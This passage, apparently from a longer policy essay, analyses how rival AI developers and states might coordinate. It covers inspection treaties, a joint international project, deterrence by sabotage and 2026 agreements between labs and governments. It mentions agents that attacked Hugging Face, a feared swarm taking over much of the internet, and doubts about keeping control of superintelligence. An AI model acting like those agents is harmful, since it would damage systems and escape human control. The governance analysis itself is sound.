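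Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this problem is worse when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, because inspectors then have to look more closely. They also found that it is worse when the technology is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, because inspectors then see a great deal that they don't need to know. AI in general has both features, and Katzke and Futerman think a treaty to control all of it would fail.

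They think a treaty limited to superintelligence could work. Building superintelligence would require the largest data centres, which satellites can see without on-site inspections. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could help detect what satellites miss. No economy depends on superintelligence yet, so inspectors would be less likely to come across sensitive information, especially if states kept the computers they use for training separate from those their militaries use.

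If that is right, AI is currently easier to inspect than Drexler expected either technology to be. But satellite images can show where a data centre is without showing what its chips are computing, and companies train ordinary commercial models in the same buildings that a superintelligence project would use. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on the number of chips far more easily than a ban on building AI that is too capable.

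Such a limit would also go out of date. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use fewer chips. If the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Five years may still be enough time to make an agreement worthwhile, provided its members expect to keep lowering the limit.

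Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. If inspectors catch one developer's secret project early enough for the other to join the race on equal terms, the cheat ends up in a shared race that it could have avoided. The table shows how often inspectors would have to catch a secret project this early to remove the advantage of cheating.

| Chance of disaster, as the tempted side sees it | Share of secret projects inspectors must catch in time |
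|---|---|
| none | 67% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |
| above 13% | none |

The third row shows the optimist who would have wrecked the agreement discussed earlier. If inspectors can catch even one secret project in five, he does better by keeping the agreement. Inspection also helps the cautious side. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, then at a 20% risk it would need to be only 44% confident in its rival, instead of 62%. So disagreement about the risk is a serious objection to relying on trust alone, but a much less serious one to an agreement with inspections.

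All this depends on detecting cheating in time. Inspectors who find a secret data centre while it is still being built have found it early enough. But if AI systems are already speeding up the research inside it, the other side may find out only when it is too far behind to respond.

States also disagree about how to respond to a state that breaks an agreement. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman think such enforcement would rarely be necessary, because no state that understood the danger would want to build superintelligence if it trusted the others even a little. They consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than inspection. They are probably right about states that share their view of the risk, but other states would be harder to hold to an agreement.

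### Building it together

Instead of agreeing to wait, competitors could agree to build the technology jointly. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed much the same for atomic energy. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed a single international institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits, while companies could keep making narrower AI systems.

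A joint project removes the rival, and with it the main reason to cut corners in the 2013 race model. Each side also has more than a promise to rely on, because its own scientists work on the project and would notice if the others cheated. Suppose each of the two developers would get 8 from a successful joint project, and working without a rival cuts the danger from 20% to 10%. Each can then expect 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2, which is a little worse than the 6 from waiting but far better than the −0.8 from racing. On these figures, a joint project makes most sense for competitors who don't believe that anyone will wait for long.

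The institution would still need somebody to enforce the ban on outside projects, so it doesn't avoid the problem of inspection. Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether a ban is politically feasible. A joint project also spreads knowledge among its partners. If they fall out, their scientists go home with what the project has learned, and the race starts again from a more dangerous point.

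If the partners keep cooperating, they create the kind of singleton Bostrom described, with nobody outside who could correct it. Several governments would at least have to agree before it did anything terrible, which is better than relying on one. But they might agree to act at everyone else's expense, and having a dozen governments on the project's board could make it hard to stop quickly in an emergency.

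In 2026 the United States and China are far from shared development. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts don't expect the two governments even to discuss technical cooperation. A smaller version, in which rivals jointly pay for safety research and share the results, would require much less of them. It would also reduce the danger from whoever develops the technology first.

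### Threatening to sabotage the leader

If rivals can't agree, each might still be afraid to go too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state would try. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of AI training data.

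They described a series of possible escalating attacks. A rival might begin by spying, then bribe insiders or tamper with training runs, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling through the internet, and finally bomb it. They thought states could already do most of this, and that MAIM therefore described the existing situation. To keep it stable, they wanted governments to say clearly what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake.

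The great attraction of deterrence by sabotage is that it needs no trust or treaty. It also works in the original prisoner's dilemma, where nobody fears a disaster. Waiting would be the better choice there even if sabotage that reduced a lone racer's score to zero succeeded only slightly more than 40% of the time.

But the threat of sabotage has to be believable. Suppose your rival races, it is too late for you to join in, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If you do nothing, your expected payoff is −4. If sabotage has an even chance of stopping your rival and returning you both to waiting, your expected payoff is 1, provided the attack doesn't start a war. If war would be as bad as the disaster, sabotage is the better choice as long as the chance of war is below about 24%. If you could still join the race, with an expected payoff of −0.8, sabotage would be the better choice only if that chance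 was below about 9%. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when you could still join the race and sabotage would be easiest.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised several doubts about MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), including whether sabotage would do more than delay a determined state and whether it would stay limited. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, based on its own judgement that a rival is about to succeed.

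Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and buildings are poor signs of how close a project is to superintelligence, since a better method can bring sudden progress without new construction. A state may therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. Defenders of MAIM can fairly reply that nuclear powers also lived with vague thresholds and didn't go to war, but those powers usually had years to learn what alarmed each other.

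Katzke and Futerman also argue that a state that protects its project from spies by putting everything in one secure place gives its rivals a single target, but if it spreads the project out, they can steal the work and keep up. They cite a war game on AI races in which the players who were behind regularly came into direct military conflict with the leader. Such games tend to encourage drama, so the result is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it doesn't support the idea that fear of sabotage prevents conflict.

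MAIM is probably better as a description of a danger than as a policy. States may well sabotage one another's AI projects whether or not anybody recommends it. The useful part of the proposal is its advice on how to keep sabotage from leading to war, and most of that advice (clear limits, some openness, a way to talk in a crisis) would belong in an agreement anyway. Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta, one of the competitors. According to VOA, he wrote in a November 2026 essay that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

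### The letter and the essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Signatories included Pachocki of OpenAI, Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found his own company.

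They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to set the pace for everybody, because they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to do so alone. Fortune (2026) found the letter careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government had recently used export controls to get Anthropic's two newest models suspended for several weeks and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

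Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter doesn't show whether it is that or a trust dilemma. In both, everyone would rather that all sides waited and can sincerely sign a letter that says so. The difference is that a signatory in a prisoner's dilemma would cheat if it could be sure of getting away with it.

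In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misdirected group of them could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought the models of 2026 were worth studying for this purpose, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

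His plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. The order is sensible because a promise to slow down is worth more if someone can check it.

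Altman agreed about the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither of them endorsed the whole plan. Admitting evaluators is the smallest concession in it. Nobody has announced a common limit on speed, which would be a far larger one.

Some critics didn't want AI companies to set the pace of development at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race driven by commercial incentives was likely to end badly, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He wanted governments to regulate the companies instead of trusting them with so much power. This objection has some force even if Amodei is sincere, because the leading company gains from any rule that preserves the current ranking.

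Amodei's November sequel moved closer to Karpf's position. It proposed a five-part law covering risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development at the frontier. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

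Mowshowitz asked Amodei whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, stopped. If not, his objection is about trust, and inspection could help to answer it. If so, he thinks going ahead is worth the risk in any case, and inspection won't change his mind. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still oppose the pause.

### The accord and the dialogue

In the White House Accord of September 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI agreed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

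The AI accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when US officials met the companies that signed it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by the same date. So it is too early to say whether the accord works.

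A company is a little more likely to keep a promise it has made publicly, because breaking it would damage its credibility somewhat. Katzke and Futerman consider this a fairly weak commitment that could not hold when survival is at stake. Auditors could matter more than the promise, because they would give each company some idea of what the others are doing, provided that people outside the audited company can read the findings.

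The accord covers only American companies. The United States and China announced their own arrangement on 25 and 26 September, after a summit in Washington. It consists of a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the American statement uses "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers, where the Chinese statement uses "AI".

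In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement. At the beginning of December, public reports still did not show whether the dialogue's own round of talks, due in November, had taken place.

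The incident channel seems the most practical part. If an AI agent from one country broke into hospital computers in the other, a quick call could keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were worth a call. The channel would reduce the risk of accidental war, but neither side could use it to find out whether the other was racing.

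Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Amodei's plan calls for both an agreement with China and tight controls on selling it chips. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

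The Chinese complaint has some merit, because if both countries stop where they are, the one that is behind stays behind. The example at the start of this section gave both sides 6 for waiting. Suppose that waiting is worth only 3 to China. At a 20% risk of disaster, a lone racer can still expect 4, so China would race even if it fully trusted the United States to wait. Waiting would look better to China only if it put the risk above 23%. Otherwise the United States would have to offer something more, such as chips or a share in the benefits. But in November Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.
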